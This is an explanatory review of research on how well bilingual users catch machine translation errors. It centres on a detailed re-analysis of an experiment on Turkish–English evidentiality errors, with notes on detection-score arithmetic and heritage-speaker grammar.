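# Can bilingual users detect errors in machine translation, and what predicts their reliance on unchecked output?

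## Machine translation errors and how their detection is measured

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text or speech by software. The term covers dedicated services such as Google Translate and DeepL, as well as general language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude when they are used to translate. The input is called the source and the output is called the target. MT makes mistakes, and the usual remedy is to have someone who knows both languages check the output, such as a bilingual nurse or a teenager who goes through a letter from the tax office for her parents. Researchers only partly understand how good such people are at finding errors and what makes them willing to use a translation that nobody has checked.

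Google's translation and search products translate around a trillion words a month for more than a billion monthly users, with almost 250 languages on offer, according to Yao (2026) in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*. These are the company's own figures, from an anniversary post by a Google vice president, and they exclude other providers. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, a survey of research on how people use MT, cite an estimate that 99.97% of MT users are not professional translators. Some want the gist of a foreign text, some want to send or publish a text in another language, and some are in the middle of a conversation. People who want the gist often cannot check the output because they don't know the source language. A bilingual who sends a translation to someone else can check it, and the recipient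 may depend on them to do so.

The best systems translate well, at least between widely used languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 round of a yearly comparison. For most language pairs, bilingual annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. The top system averaged 90.5 from English into Chinese, 82.1 into Italian and 11.5 into Maasai, a language of Kenya. The organisers chose hard texts, and different people scored each language, so the scores cannot be used to rank languages against one another, although these factors are unlikely to fully explain a score as low as 11.5. Human translations of the same texts reached the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

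Machine translations still contain errors. Annotators marked an average of 1.0 minor and 0.2 major errors per passage in Japanese, and 3.2 minor and 1.7 major errors per passage in Icelandic. These averages cover all the systems that people rated, including weak ones. Passages were roughly 100 words long, often more. The Japanese output had about one major error in every five passages, so someone checking it could easily stop expecting them.

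### Adequacy errors and fluency errors

An adequacy error changes, adds or drops meaning, however natural the translation sounds. A fluency error sounds wrong in the target language, whether or not the meaning is preserved. For example, the French sentence "J'ai trente ans" means "I am thirty years old". Translating it as "I have thirty years" is a fluency error because no native English speaker would say it that way, though most would work out what it meant. Translating it as "I am forty years old" is an adequacy error, and a reader who sees only the English has no reason to doubt it.

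Errors in real translations can be just as fluent. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish news report that relays BBC interviews with translators, describes a legal text in which "Madame X, épouse Y" (Mrs X, wife of Y) became a sentence about X marrying Y. In a medical text, the Greek letter μ (micro) became "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. Carol Bereuter, the medical translator who saw the second error, told the BBC that such mistakes have become much harder to find because the text now flows.

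That is one practitioner's impression, but the way the software works makes it plausible. Modern systems learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text to produce words that are probable given the source and the words already written. Their mistranslations therefore tend to be in good English. In the same Realtid report, François Yvon, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, similarly distinguished what is probably right from what is right.

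Clumsy wording prompts readers to look again, but fluent output can contain an adequacy error without giving them that warning. Readers seem to rely on wording as a cue. Carpuat and colleagues report that fluency errors lower people's trust in MT more than adequacy errors do, although an adequacy error can do more to mislead someone who acts on the text. Kenny (2022), in *Machine translation for everyone*, a textbook for general users, warns that people who don't know a text was machine-translated may not realise that MT has introduced inaccuracies.

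A person who knows only the target language can catch fluency errors and the occasional adequacy error that produces nonsense or contradicts something the person already knows. Catching other adequacy errors requires comparing the translation with the source. Bilingual users can do this, but if they only skim the translation, they have no advantage over a monolingual reader.

Even experienced annotators disagree about what counts as a translation error. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared separate rounds of human annotation on the same English–German and Chinese–English translations. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Annotators scored 0.51 on where the errors were, even though two marked stretches counted as a match if they shared a single character.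 When severity also had to match, the score was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Agreement on which passages contained no errors was only 0.10. The passages were mostly long, which gave annotators many small things to disagree about, so agreement on a single short sentence might well be higher.

Experimenters can plant errors by changing one thing in a correct translation, which removes disagreement about what counts as an error. The main experiment on early and late bilinguals, which tested Turkish–English speakers, used this method. The method is less realistic, because a planted error in a short sentence may be easier or harder to spot than the errors MT makes in a real letter, and participants typically meet far more errors than they would in normal use.

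### Early, late and heritage bilinguals

Age of acquisition is the age at which a person began to learn their second language. Early bilinguals began before a cut-off age chosen by the researchers, and late bilinguals began after it. The Turkish–English experiment uses a cut-off of 12. Any cut-off is a little arbitrary. This one groups people who started at 13 with people who started at 30 rather than with those who started at 11.

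A heritage speaker is someone who learned a family language at home while another language dominated school and society, such as a child of Turkish parents who grows up in Chicago. Studies often recruit heritage speakers as their early bilinguals. In *Looking at the evidence in visual world*, Arslan, Bastiaanse and Felser (2015) use both terms for the group of adults they compare with late bilingual speakers of Turkish and German. The terms are not always interchangeable, because a child who grows up with two languages and goes to school in both is an early bilingual but would be poorly described as a heritage speaker.

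Neither label indicates how well a person knows either language. Proficiency, which is how well someone understands and uses a language, can rise or fall over a lifetime, while age of acquisition is fixed. Dominance describes which of a person's two languages is stronger or used more in daily life.

Early and late bilinguals can differ in proficiency and language dominance as well as in the age at which they learned their second language, so comparing the two groups may not show which factor matters. For example, a woman who grew up in Ankara, started English at 14 and has worked in London for twenty years is a late bilingual with strong Turkish and English. Her London-born daughter, who started English as a toddler, is an early bilingual and a heritage speaker. Her English is much stronger than her Turkish, which is good enough for family conversation but not always for a rental contract.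 If the mother is better at checking an English translation of a Turkish contract, the age at which each learned English is only one possible reason. The mother also went to school in Turkish, knows more Turkish words and has signed more contracts. An experiment comparing thirty such mothers with thirty such daughters has the same problem unless the researchers measure proficiency and dominance separately or choose participants who don't fit the pattern, such as early bilinguals with strong Turkish.

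Carpuat and colleagues list the idea that any bilingual person can translate among common misconceptions about translation. Professional translators usually know a subject area as well as two languages, and they work from a brief that sets out who will read the text and why. A bilingual person whom a colleague asks to look over a translation may have neither the subject knowledge nor a brief.

### Detection, trust, preference and reliance

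Detection is noticing that a translation is wrong. Trust is a belief about how accurate or dependable MT is. Preference is how much a person says they would choose MT in a given setting, such as a clinic or a court. Reliance is behaviour: the person sends the message, signs the form or takes the tablet. These four do not always occur together. Someone can think MT mediocre and still prefer it because it is free and instant, and someone who is good at spotting errors can act on a bad translation because she never compared it with the source. Trust can change even when the text does not. Carpuat and colleagues cite work in which people perceived identical translations differently depending on whether the label named a machine or a human as the translator. Reliance is not in itself a mistake, since much of the output is correct and checking takes time and effort. Few studies measure more than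 two of the four, so findings about one are often applied to another. A questionnaire on trust is weak evidence about what people do with a translation when they are in a hurry.

### The detection score

Detection has the most exact measure of the four, and its arithmetic is easy to misread. In a typical experiment, participants see source sentences with translations, some of which are wrong, and judge whether each translation is right. Psychologists call this a signal-detection problem, in which the error is the signal and the participant has to tell sentences that contain it from those that don't. Each judgment has four possible outcomes.

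| | Participant judges it wrong | Participant judges it right |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation is wrong** | catch | miss |
| **Translation is right** | false rejection | correct acceptance |

The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong translations that the participant judges wrong. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of right translations that the participant judges wrong. A high catch rate alone proves very little, because anyone can reach 100% by rejecting everything. The detection score corrects for this with a subtraction:

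detection score = d − f

A participant who rejects everything (d = 1, f = 1) scores 0, as does one who accepts everything, and one who decides by coin flip scores about 0. A perfect checker (d = 1, f = 0) scores 1. A negative score means that the participant rejected correct translations more often than wrong ones.

Some researchers do the sum from the other side. They take the rate at which people accept right translations and subtract the rate at which people accept wrong ones. The first of these rates is 1 − f, since a participant accepts every right translation that he does not reject, and by the same reasoning the second is 1 − d. The subtraction then gives

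(1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f

which is the same score. Only the labels differ, and they can confuse: in a paper that works this way a "hit" is a good translation that the participant accepted, and has nothing to do with catching an error.

A score of 0.32 is the difference between two rates, and many pairs of rates have that same difference. The score means that people caught 32% of the errors only when the rate being subtracted is zero. The table gives three possible pairs and the results each would produce in a batch of 1,000 translations of which 100 are wrong.

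| Catch rate (d) | False rejection rate (f) | Detection score (d − f) | Errors missed, out of 100 | Right translations rejected, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 34% | 0.32 | 34 | 306 |
| 32% | 0% | 0.32 | 68 | 0 |
| 100% | 68% | 0.32 | 0 | 612 |

These two checkers have the same score but are not equally useful. One never rejects a good translation but catches only 32% of errors. The other catches every error but also rejects 612 good translations, which might be acceptable for a dosage leaflet but would be absurd for restaurant menus. A score of 0.32 is compatible with any catch rate from 32% to 100%, so a study has to report d and f separately to show what share of errors people caught.

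If half of the translations in an experiment are wrong, the score determines overall accuracy. Accuracy is then the average of d and 1 − f, or (1 + score) ÷ 2, which is 66% for all three checkers. At other error rates, checkers with the same score can differ in accuracy. In the batch above, where one translation in ten is wrong, the checker with d = 66% and f = 34% judges 660 of the 1,000 translations correctly. The checker who never misses an error judges 388 correctly. The checker who never rejects a good translation is the most accurate, with 932 correct, but also misses the most errors.

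Group averages can also hide differences between individuals. A mean score of 0.32 could come from a group in which everyone performs at about that level, or from one in which a third do the task almost perfectly while the rest guess. The difference would matter a great deal to an employer choosing someone to check translations.

Many researchers use a related measure, d-prime, which converts the two rates to positions on a normal curve and then subtracts one from the other (the d does not refer to the catch rate above). They pair it with a measure of response bias, which is a person's general tendency to answer "right" or "wrong" regardless of the sentence.

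A habit of answering "right" may matter a good deal when people judge MT. In *Second language processing of errors in Korean-to-English machine-translated output*, Chung (2024) found that Korean learners of English generally had more difficulty rejecting mistranslations than accepting correct translations. This habit could produce that pattern, but so could errors too subtle for the learners to see, since people who notice nothing wrong would also naturally answer "right". The two explanations call for different remedies, because a warning to be more suspicious might help people with the habit, while people who cannot see the errors would probably just reject more good translations.

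## An experiment on error detection by early and late Turkish-English bilinguals

Tosun's *Machine translation* (2024) reports the main experiment comparing early and late bilinguals as checkers of machine translation. Tosun showed 36 Turkish–English bilinguals short sentences with translations, half of which were wrong, and asked whether each translation was accurate. The late bilinguals did much better than the early ones on some kinds of sentence but no better on others. Every error involved the same feature of Turkish grammar, and readers need to understand that feature to interpret the results.

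### Evidentiality in Turkish and English

Evidentiality is the way a language marks how the speaker knows something. A Turkish speaker who describes a past event normally has to choose between two verb endings. On the traditional account, -di is for events that she witnessed and -miş is for events that she inferred or heard about. Tosun's example sentences differ only in this ending:

- *Suna eski kocasını affetti*: Suna forgave her ex-husband, and the speaker saw it happen.
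- *Suna eski kocasını affetmiş*: Suna forgave her ex-husband, or so the speaker has heard or worked out.

The -di ending becomes -ti after some consonants, as it does here. Someone might say *affetmiş*, with the same ending, whether Suna's sister told her the news or she saw the couple holding hands outside a cinema.

English speakers can leave this information out. They can say "Suna forgave her ex-husband" whether they watched the reconciliation or heard about it from a neighbour. Peterson, Déchaine and Sauerland (2018) explain in *Evidence from Evidentials* that speakers who want to be more specific can use adverbs, modal verbs or ordinary verbs. One of their examples is "Apparently, it's raining", said by someone who has just seen a person come in with a wet umbrella.

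Translators working into Turkish therefore have to pick an ending even when the English doesn't indicate which one fits. Those working from Turkish have to decide whether to express -miş at all, and then choose between phrases such as "apparently", "it seemed" and "must have", which don't mean quite the same thing. The choice also affects how sure the speaker sounds, because people tend to take a firsthand statement as more certain. This could matter in a witness statement, for example.

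### Participants, sentences and procedure

Tosun recruited 15 late and 21 early bilinguals in the United States and South Africa, dividing them by whether they started learning English before or after age 12. The late bilinguals grew up in Turkey and learned English after emigrating for work or education. The early bilinguals were mostly heritage speakers, who used Turkish at home and English at school.

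| | Late bilinguals | Early bilinguals |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 15 | 21 |
| Mean age | 33 | 17.6 |
| Own rating of their Turkish, out of 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Own rating of their English, out of 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Share of daily language use that is English | 40% | about 78% |

The groups differ in every row, so a gap in their scores may not be due to the age at which they learned English. All 36 participants were women. Tosun had planned to recruit equal numbers of men and women, but only the women responded fully.

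The sentences came from an earlier experiment in *Lost in translation, apparently* (Tosun and Filipović, 2022), in which bilinguals wrote the translations themselves. For the new study, Tosun put the sentences through Google Translate and edited the output, adding or removing English phrases and changing Turkish endings to make an accurate and an inaccurate version of each type. The table applies her description to her own example, in which Suna becomes Sue when the source is English.

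| Source sentence | Accurate translation | Inaccurate translation |
|---|---|---|
| *Suna eski kocasını affetti* (firsthand) | Suna forgave her ex-husband | Apparently, Suna forgave her ex-husband |
| *Suna eski kocasını affetmiş* (non-firsthand) | Apparently, Suna forgave her ex-husband | Suna forgave her ex-husband |
| Sue forgave her ex-husband (firsthand) | *Sue eski kocasını affetti* | *Sue eski kocasını affetmiş* |
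| It seemed Sue forgave her ex-husband (non-firsthand) | *Sue eski kocasını affetmiş* | *Sue eski kocasını affetti* |

The experiment used four types of source sentence, each with accurate and inaccurate translations, giving eight conditions. Each participant judged ten sentence pairs per condition, or 80 in all.

The experiment ran online and took about 45 minutes. Participants first answered questions about their languages and their use of MT, including how much they would prefer it in various settings. They then saw each source sentence beside its translation, and both stayed on the screen while they decided, with no time limit. Participants were told that the translations came from an MT tool and were asked to read carefully, judge whether each was accurate and describe any inaccuracy they found.

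### The detection scores

Each participant received a detection score for each type of source sentence, based on ten accurate and ten inaccurate translations. Because half the translations were inaccurate, each score converts directly into the share of correct judgments, shown in the last column. The standard error indicates how much a group's mean would typically vary if Tosun repeated the experiment with similar participants.

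| Direction and type of sentence | Group | Mean detection score | Standard error | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English, firsthand | Late | 0.95 | 0.08 | 98% |
| | Early | 0.46 | 0.07 | 73% |
| English to Turkish, firsthand | Late | 0.55 | 0.10 | 78% |
| | Early | 0.18 | 0.08 | 59% |
| Turkish to English, non-firsthand | Late | −0.22 | 0.15 | 39% |
| | Early | 0.00 | 0.13 | 50% |
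| English to Turkish, non-firsthand | Late | 0.40 | 0.09 | 70% |
| | Early | 0.24 | 0.07 | 62% |

The late bilinguals' advantage depended on the type of sentence, a pattern statisticians call an interaction. Averaged over both directions, they scored 0.75 on firsthand sentences, and the early bilinguals scored 0.32. On non-firsthand sentences, the two groups scored about the same (0.09 for late and 0.12 for early). Tosun reports no test of the difference between the groups over all the sentences, so her general statement that late bilinguals were better at detecting errors rests on the firsthand sentences.

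The gap between firsthand and non-firsthand sentences also depended on the direction of translation. From Turkish to English, participants scored 0.81 higher on firsthand sentences, while from English to Turkish the difference was only 0.05. The gap was largest among late bilinguals, whose scores from Turkish to English were nearly perfect on firsthand sentences but below zero on non-firsthand ones.

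On firsthand sentences from Turkish to English, the late bilinguals led by 0.49, a significant difference (p = 0.001). From English to Turkish they led by 0.37, which was not significant (p = 0.18), but Tosun overstates this result by writing that the difference disappeared. She used the Bonferroni method, which reduces the risk of chance findings by applying a stricter test to each comparison when there are many, and eight means can be compared in 28 pairs. Going by the figures in the table, a lead of 0.37 is nearly three times its standard error and would normally be significant if it were the only comparison. The late bilinguals probably had an advantage here too, though the evidence for it is weaker.

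Neither group's average differed detectably from chance on non-firsthand sentences translated from Turkish to English. The early bilinguals averaged exactly 0, and the late bilinguals averaged −0.22, about one and a half standard errors below 0. But individual scores varied too much for everyone to have been guessing. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 among individual scores, compared with about 0.22 if every participant had tossed a coin for each of the 20 sentence pairs. Some participants must have scored well above 0 and others well below it, so at least some of them were following a rule that Tosun's scoring treats as wrong.

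### The figure of 32%

In her discussion, Tosun puts the average accuracy in detecting these errors at 32%. It is easy to take this to mean that bilinguals caught about a third of the errors and missed the rest. The number is in fact the mean of the eight detection scores in the table, which add up to 2.56:

2.56 ÷ 8 = 0.32

This mean weights both groups equally. Weighting them by size gives 0.30. Either way, participants judged about two thirds of the sentence pairs correctly.

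Tosun does not report the share of errors caught, and a positive score gives only a minimum. The late bilinguals must have caught at least 95% of the errors in firsthand sentences from Turkish to English. For most other conditions, the possible range is too wide to be useful. Across all eight means, the average catch rate could be anywhere from 35% to 97%.

Tosun's definition of a hit is ambiguous, which makes the formula slightly uncertain. She clearly defines a false alarm as an inaccurate translation that the participant judged correct, but she defines hits as the "total number of detections of translation accuracy correctly". This most naturally means accurate translations that the participant accepted, and subtracting false alarms from those hits gives the detection score as defined earlier. But it could also mean all correct judgments, including rejections of inaccurate translations.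 If Tosun subtracted the false alarm rate from the share of all judgments that were correct, a participant who accepted everything would score −0.5 instead of 0, so a habit of answering "accurate" could by itself explain the negative score. The calculations here use the first reading.

### A preference for plain sentences

A participant could do very well on the firsthand sentences from Turkish without reading any Turkish. She could accept every plain English sentence and reject every one with "apparently" or "it seemed", perhaps because the phrase looks like something the software wrongly added. She would score 1 on firsthand sentences, where all the plain translations are accurate and all those with a phrase are inaccurate, and −1 on non-firsthand sentences, where the reverse is true. The late bilinguals' scores, 0.95 on firsthand sentences and −0.22 on non-firsthand ones, look like a milder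 version of this pattern.

The two scores can be combined to separate this leaning from real sensitivity to the Turkish ending. Call the firsthand score F and the non-firsthand score in the same direction N. Then

sensitivity = (F + N) ÷ 2

leaning = (F − N) ÷ 2

Sensitivity is how much more often people accepted a given wording when it matched the source than when it did not. Leaning is how much more often they accepted the plain wording than the alternative, whatever the source. The plain wording is the sentence without a phrase such as "apparently" in English, and the verb with -di in Turkish. The participant who ignores the Turkish has a sensitivity of 0 and a leaning of 1.

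| Direction | Group | Sensitivity | Leaning towards the plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | Late | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| | Early | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| English to Turkish | Late | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| | Early | 0.21 | −0.03 |

From Turkish to English, the late bilinguals accepted plain sentences about 59 percentage points more often than sentences with a phrase. The early bilinguals had a weaker preference for plain sentences. This difference in preference accounts for most of the late group's lead of 0.49 on firsthand sentences in this direction, and greater sensitivity to the ending accounts for only about 0.14. From English to Turkish, where neither group had much of a preference, the late bilinguals' lead in sensitivity was about 0.27. The late bilinguals do seem to have been more alert to evidentiality, but their near-perfect score exaggerates how much.

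Tosun did not do this analysis. The published means are not enough to show how reliable the differences in sensitivity are without the individual scores, which she offers on request.

She thinks direction had an effect because phrases such as "apparently" made the source of information more conspicuous in English. This fits the firsthand sentences, where the error was an extra phrase that participants could notice. In the non-firsthand sentences the error was a missing phrase, so nothing in the English would alert a reader who had only skimmed the Turkish ending. From Turkish to English, then, the two kinds of sentence also differed in whether the error added or omitted a phrase, and additions might be easier to spot than omissions even when evidentiality isn't involved. From English to Turkish, both kinds of error were a change of ending, and the difference between firsthand and non-firsthand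 sentences almost disappeared.

### Whether the planted errors are errors

Accepting "Suna forgave her ex-husband" as a translation of *affetmiş* counts as a mistake in this experiment, but many translators would write that. Üzüm, Demir and Polat's *Türkçe Dil Bilgisel Kanıtsalların Kurgusal Anlatıda Kullanımı ve İngilizceye Çevirisi* (2023) compared Orhan Pamuk's novel *My Name Is Red* with Erdağ Göknar's published English translation and found that the English often did not reflect the indirect meaning of -miş. In one passage, a character uses this ending to conclude that people cannot fall in love by looking at a picture, but the English states the conclusion as plain fact. Elsewhere the translator marked hearsay with added phrases such as "I was told" and "I've heard tell".

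Üzüm and colleagues regard the omissions as a loss of meaning and recommend words such as "apparently" and "reportedly" to prevent it. Tosun is right that something goes missing, but a bilingual who accepts the plain English sentence is applying the same standard as a professional translator did in print. In a novel, the surrounding sentences can also make the source of information clear, whereas Tosun's sentences stood alone.

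The lack of context may also have caused problems with the accurate translations. The -miş ending covers both inference and hearsay, and Üzüm and colleagues point out that its meaning is hard to determine when an experiment presents a single sentence. Tosun used "must have" as one of her English equivalents. A participant who read *affetmiş* as gossip could reasonably reject "Suna must have forgiven her ex-husband", since it sounds as though the speaker inferred it. That answer would lower the participant's score even though she had understood the Turkish.

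The -di ending raises a different difficulty, because linguists disagree about whether it marks firsthand knowledge. On one view it is only a past tense, and listeners assume that the speaker was present unless something suggests otherwise. Üzüm and colleagues take a similar position, noting that Turkish speakers use -di for historical events that nobody alive witnessed and in remarks such as *büyüdün* ("you've grown"), which describes a process the speaker did not observe.

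Recent evidence from native speakers also counts against a strict rule that -di is only for events the speaker witnessed. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, gave 75 native speakers in Turkey sentences with the last word missing. The information always came from somebody else, either a trustworthy source, such as a text message from the council about the water supply, or a less trustworthy one, such as the lady next door. Under a strict rule, nobody should have used -di. Among the answers with either ending, people chose -di 68% of the time when the source was trustworthy and 52% when it was less so. Trust in the source evidently affected the choice, as well as whether the speaker saw the event.

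These sentences began with "according to", so the source was already clear and the verb ending mattered less. Tosun's sentences had no such opening, so dropping "it seemed" from the Turkish translation removes the only sign of doubt. That makes *affetti* a fairly convincing error in that condition. Counting *affetmiş* as an error in the reverse condition is less convincing. "Sue forgave her ex-husband" doesn't indicate whether the speaker saw anything, and a Turkish speaker who had heard the news from a friend would ordinarily say *affetmiş*. Tosun counts it as an error because she treats the plain English sentence as firsthand. *Affetmiş* does add information that the English leaves open, but so does *affetti* on the traditional account.

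The added "apparently" is probably the clearest error of the four, since it introduces doubt that isn't in the Turkish. The missing "apparently" is the least clear. Excluding that condition raises the late bilinguals' average from 0.42 to 0.63 and the early bilinguals' from 0.22 to 0.29. The late group still scores higher, but bilinguals in general look less poor at the task.

Participants' descriptions of the inaccuracies would help settle some of this. They could show whether someone rejected a translation because "apparently" was missing, which is what Tosun wanted participants to notice, or because she disliked the choice of "ex-husband". Both answers count the same. Tosun collected these descriptions but does not report an analysis of them.

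### How far the results apply to ordinary checking

All the errors in the experiment were in evidentiality, the grammatical marking of how a speaker knows something. Sensitivity to -miş may not predict whether a bilingual would notice a wrong date, a missing "not" or a dose in the wrong unit, none of which the experiment tested. Evidentiality is also unusually hard for heritage speakers, who often have less command of it than people who grew up in Turkey. The gap between the groups could well be smaller for errors that can be detected just by knowing common words.

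The planted errors may also differ from those that software makes. Tosun studied users rather than the quality of MT, and she does not report how often Google Translate mishandled evidentiality before she edited its output. Her design has equal numbers of errors in each direction and of each type, but the errors of real systems may be much less balanced. Karakaş and Şimşek also gave fill-in-the-blank sentences to ten language models, and several showed a strong bias towards -di. Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT used it in 98.5% of its usable answers with trustworthy sources and 88.9% with untrustworthy ones. A translation system with the same bias would often replace "it seemed" with a firm statement and would rarely introduce hearsay, although filling in blanks is a different task from translation.

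The instructions probably made participants more vigilant than ordinary users. They knew that some translations might be inaccurate, and they had both texts in front of them and no time limit. After a few dozen sentences with "apparently" and "it seemed", some of them may have worked out what the study was about. Someone translating a message from her landlord has no such prompting and may never look at the source again, so she would probably catch fewer of the same errors. The low scores on non-firsthand sentences are harder to interpret, because they mix errors participants failed to notice with wording they noticed and found acceptable.

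### The case for the design, and what has followed

Such narrow errors have advantages. Accurate and inaccurate translations differed only in a phrase or an ending, so participants had little else to react to. With errors from real documents, one group might do better because it knew more medical vocabulary or because its errors happened to be more obvious. Tosun also counterbalanced the materials by varying across participants which sentences appeared in which form and which direction came first, so an unusually easy sentence could not favour one condition throughout.

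The sample of 36 is small, but Tosun calculated in advance that 30 people would give a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in a design that compared groups across repeated conditions. The chance of detecting a difference between two individual means may be lower, particularly after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The 15 emigrants and 21 mostly teenage or young adult heritage speakers also may not be representative of late and early bilinguals elsewhere.

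The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests suggest two different sample sizes, which Tosun does not explain. The tests on detection scores have 34, which fits 36 people in two groups, but the tests on how often the groups used MT and how much they trusted it have 45, which would fit 47 people. Some participants might have answered the questionnaire and then dropped out before the sentence task. The discrepancy does not directly affect the detection results.

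No replication of the experiment appears to have been published. The closest later work is *Better late than early* (Tosun and Filipović, 2024), which also concerns evidentiality in Turkish–English bilinguals and examines the effect of formal training in the second language. Participants in both that study and the earlier *Lost in translation, apparently* produced translations rather than judging a machine's. In the earlier study, people translated firsthand information more correctly than non-firsthand information in both directions, which broadly agrees with the detection results. Early bilinguals also tended to leave out the non-firsthand meaning when they translated from Turkish, so the "inaccurate" plain sentences in the detection experiment are close to what many of them would have written themselves.

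Arslan and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested how Turkish–German bilinguals matched sentences with pictures. Both early and late bilinguals had more trouble with firsthand endings than with non-firsthand ones, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The task involved no German translation, so a preference for plain sentences or a failure to notice a missing "apparently" could not have affected the results. This contrast is a further reason to suspect that the English wording explains much of the firsthand advantage Tosun found, although the studies also differ in their second language and in the skill they measured.

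## Why the age at which a language is learned might affect error detection

In Tosun's experiment, late bilinguals were much better than early bilinguals at detecting errors in the firsthand sentences, with average detection scores of 0.75 and 0.32. Tosun grouped people by when they started learning English, but the errors she planted all depended on a Turkish verb ending, and both groups had grown up speaking Turkish. It isn't obvious why starting English at 15 instead of 5 would make someone better at Turkish.

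The most likely reason that age matters is how people spend the years between 5 and 15. Someone who starts English at 15 has usually lived and gone to school in Turkish until then. Someone who starts at 5 has often done so because her family lives in an English-speaking country. If this fully explains the effect, the age at which a person started English is only a rough guide to how much Turkish she knows, and an employer who needs someone to check translations would do better to test candidates' Turkish.

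### How early and late bilinguals translate evidential sentences

*Lost in translation, apparently* studied similar groups of emigrants and heritage speakers in the United States and Britain. The participants wrote the translations themselves and judged how likely it was that each event had really happened.

According to Tosun's later summary, the two groups translated firsthand sentences about equally well but differed on non-firsthand ones. Late bilinguals noticed expressions such as "apparently" when they translated into Turkish, while early bilinguals tended to ignore -miş when they translated into English. This looks like the reverse of the detection experiment, where the groups differed on firsthand sentences.

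The results are easier to reconcile if we imagine someone who ignores evidentiality altogether. She would translate firsthand *affetti* correctly as "forgave", but she would also translate non-firsthand *affetmiş* as "forgave" and lose the hearsay. When she judges other people's translations, she can go wrong on both kinds of sentence, because she needs the Turkish ending to know whether "apparently" belongs. A group that is less sensitive to the ending should therefore do worse at translating non-firsthand sentences but could do worse at judging either kind. In the detection experiment, the late bilinguals' preference for plain English sentences probably hid some of their advantage on non-firsthand sentences from Turkish.

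Late bilinguals were also more inclined to believe that an event had happened when the sentence presented it as firsthand, so evidentiality affected their beliefs as well as their wording. Tosun and Filipović attribute the differences between the groups partly to which language was stronger and partly to how people had acquired their languages. These two factors varied together in their sample, as they did in Tosun's.

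### Tests in Turkish alone

If early bilinguals have trouble with the Turkish ending itself, they should also have trouble with it in tasks that involve no translation. In *Insights into the time course of evidentiality processing in Turkish heritage speakers* (2023), researchers in Sydney tested 23 heritage speakers, who had started English by age 5, and 30 emigrants who had grown up in Turkey. Each of 104 test sentences opened with the Turkish for "I am sure that I saw" or "others say they saw it". The ending of the verb that followed either matched or contradicted this opening. Participants pressed a key to reveal each word and then judged whether the sentence was grammatically coherent.

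The heritage speakers were less accurate than the emigrants and accepted about half of the contradictory sentences. The researchers' conclusion that the heritage speakers lacked sensitivity to the endings is a little too strong. If they accepted exactly half of the contradictory sentences, the published statistical model implies that they accepted roughly 77% of correct sentences with -di and 65% of those with -miş. These rates correspond to detection scores of about 0.27 and 0.15. The early bilinguals in Tosun's experiment had a similar sensitivity, a little over 0.2 in each direction, so they may have checked translations about as well as their Turkish allowed.

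*One suitcase, two grammars* reports a listening task in which the same Sydney heritage speakers had to respond as soon as they heard a word that made a sentence unacceptable. They were again slower and less accurate than emigrants.

Heritage speakers also have trouble with grammar other than evidentiality. In the Netherlands, *Processing grammatical evidentiality and time reference in Turkish heritage and monolingual speakers* (2017) compared responses to wrong evidential endings with responses to verbs that referred to the wrong time. Heritage speakers did worse than monolinguals on both, and made more mistakes on evidentiality. Karayayla and Schmid (2019), in *L1 Attrition as a Function of Age at Onset*, cite a study in which heritage speakers in the United States had a weaker grasp of Hindi case marking than first-generation immigrants. Early bilinguals may therefore miss other errors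 that depend on the grammar of the family language, though probably fewer than they miss in evidentiality.

Late bilinguals do not always have the advantage, however. They did no better than early bilinguals in Arslan and colleagues' picture-matching task, and both groups differed from monolinguals (reviewed in Abashidze, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023, *Integration of visual context in early and late bilingual language processing*).

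Karaca (2018), in *Comprehension of Evidentiality in Spoken Turkish*, found a similar weakening among immigrants in Canada. Monolinguals in Turkey slowed down when an ending contradicted its context. First-generation immigrants slowed down later in the sentence for -miş and showed no slowdown for -di. Heritage speakers showed no slowdown for either. Living mostly in another language can weaken a person's first language, a process linguists call attrition. A late bilingual who left Turkey thirty years ago and rarely speaks Turkish may not be a reliable checker.

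### Explanations for the late bilinguals' advantage

Early and late bilinguals differ in at least six ways that could affect how well they detect errors. Each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Age of starting English | Early starters do worse even when their Turkish is equally strong |
| Dominance in Turkish | Early starters whose Turkish is stronger than their English do as well as late starters |
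| Schooling and literacy in Turkish | Heritage speakers who went to school in Turkish do better than those who did not |
| Explicit knowledge of grammar | People who have learned the rules do well, including adults who learned Turkish in a classroom |
| Chronological age | The gap disappears when both groups are the same age |
| Experience with MT | Frequent users do better in both groups and on most kinds of error |

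Turkish children start to produce evidential endings between about 18 months and 3 years, but the Sydney paper cites evidence that they can take until 7 to master the distinction these endings mark. A child who moves into English at 5 might therefore never finish learning the distinction, while a child who grows up in Turkey and starts English at 9 should already have mastered it. If so, the relevant cutoff would be closer to 7 than to the 12 that Tosun used.

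The Sydney emigrants started English at school in Turkey between the ages of 6 and 17, at 11.5 on average. Tosun's cut-off would class many of them as early bilinguals, yet as a group they did better than the heritage speakers. Evidently, someone who grows up in Turkey can start English before 12 and still have a good command of evidentiality. Comparing emigrants who started at 7 with those who started at 15 would test the effect of starting age more directly.

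Some evidence suggests that the age at which a language is learned matters in itself. In *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*, Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013) found that Turkish speakers who learned English later had worse memory for non-firsthand sources in English than those who learned it earlier. Late learners may carry over a Turkish habit of giving less weight to secondhand information. But they may also have used Turkish more in daily life, which could maintain the habit regardless of when they started learning English.

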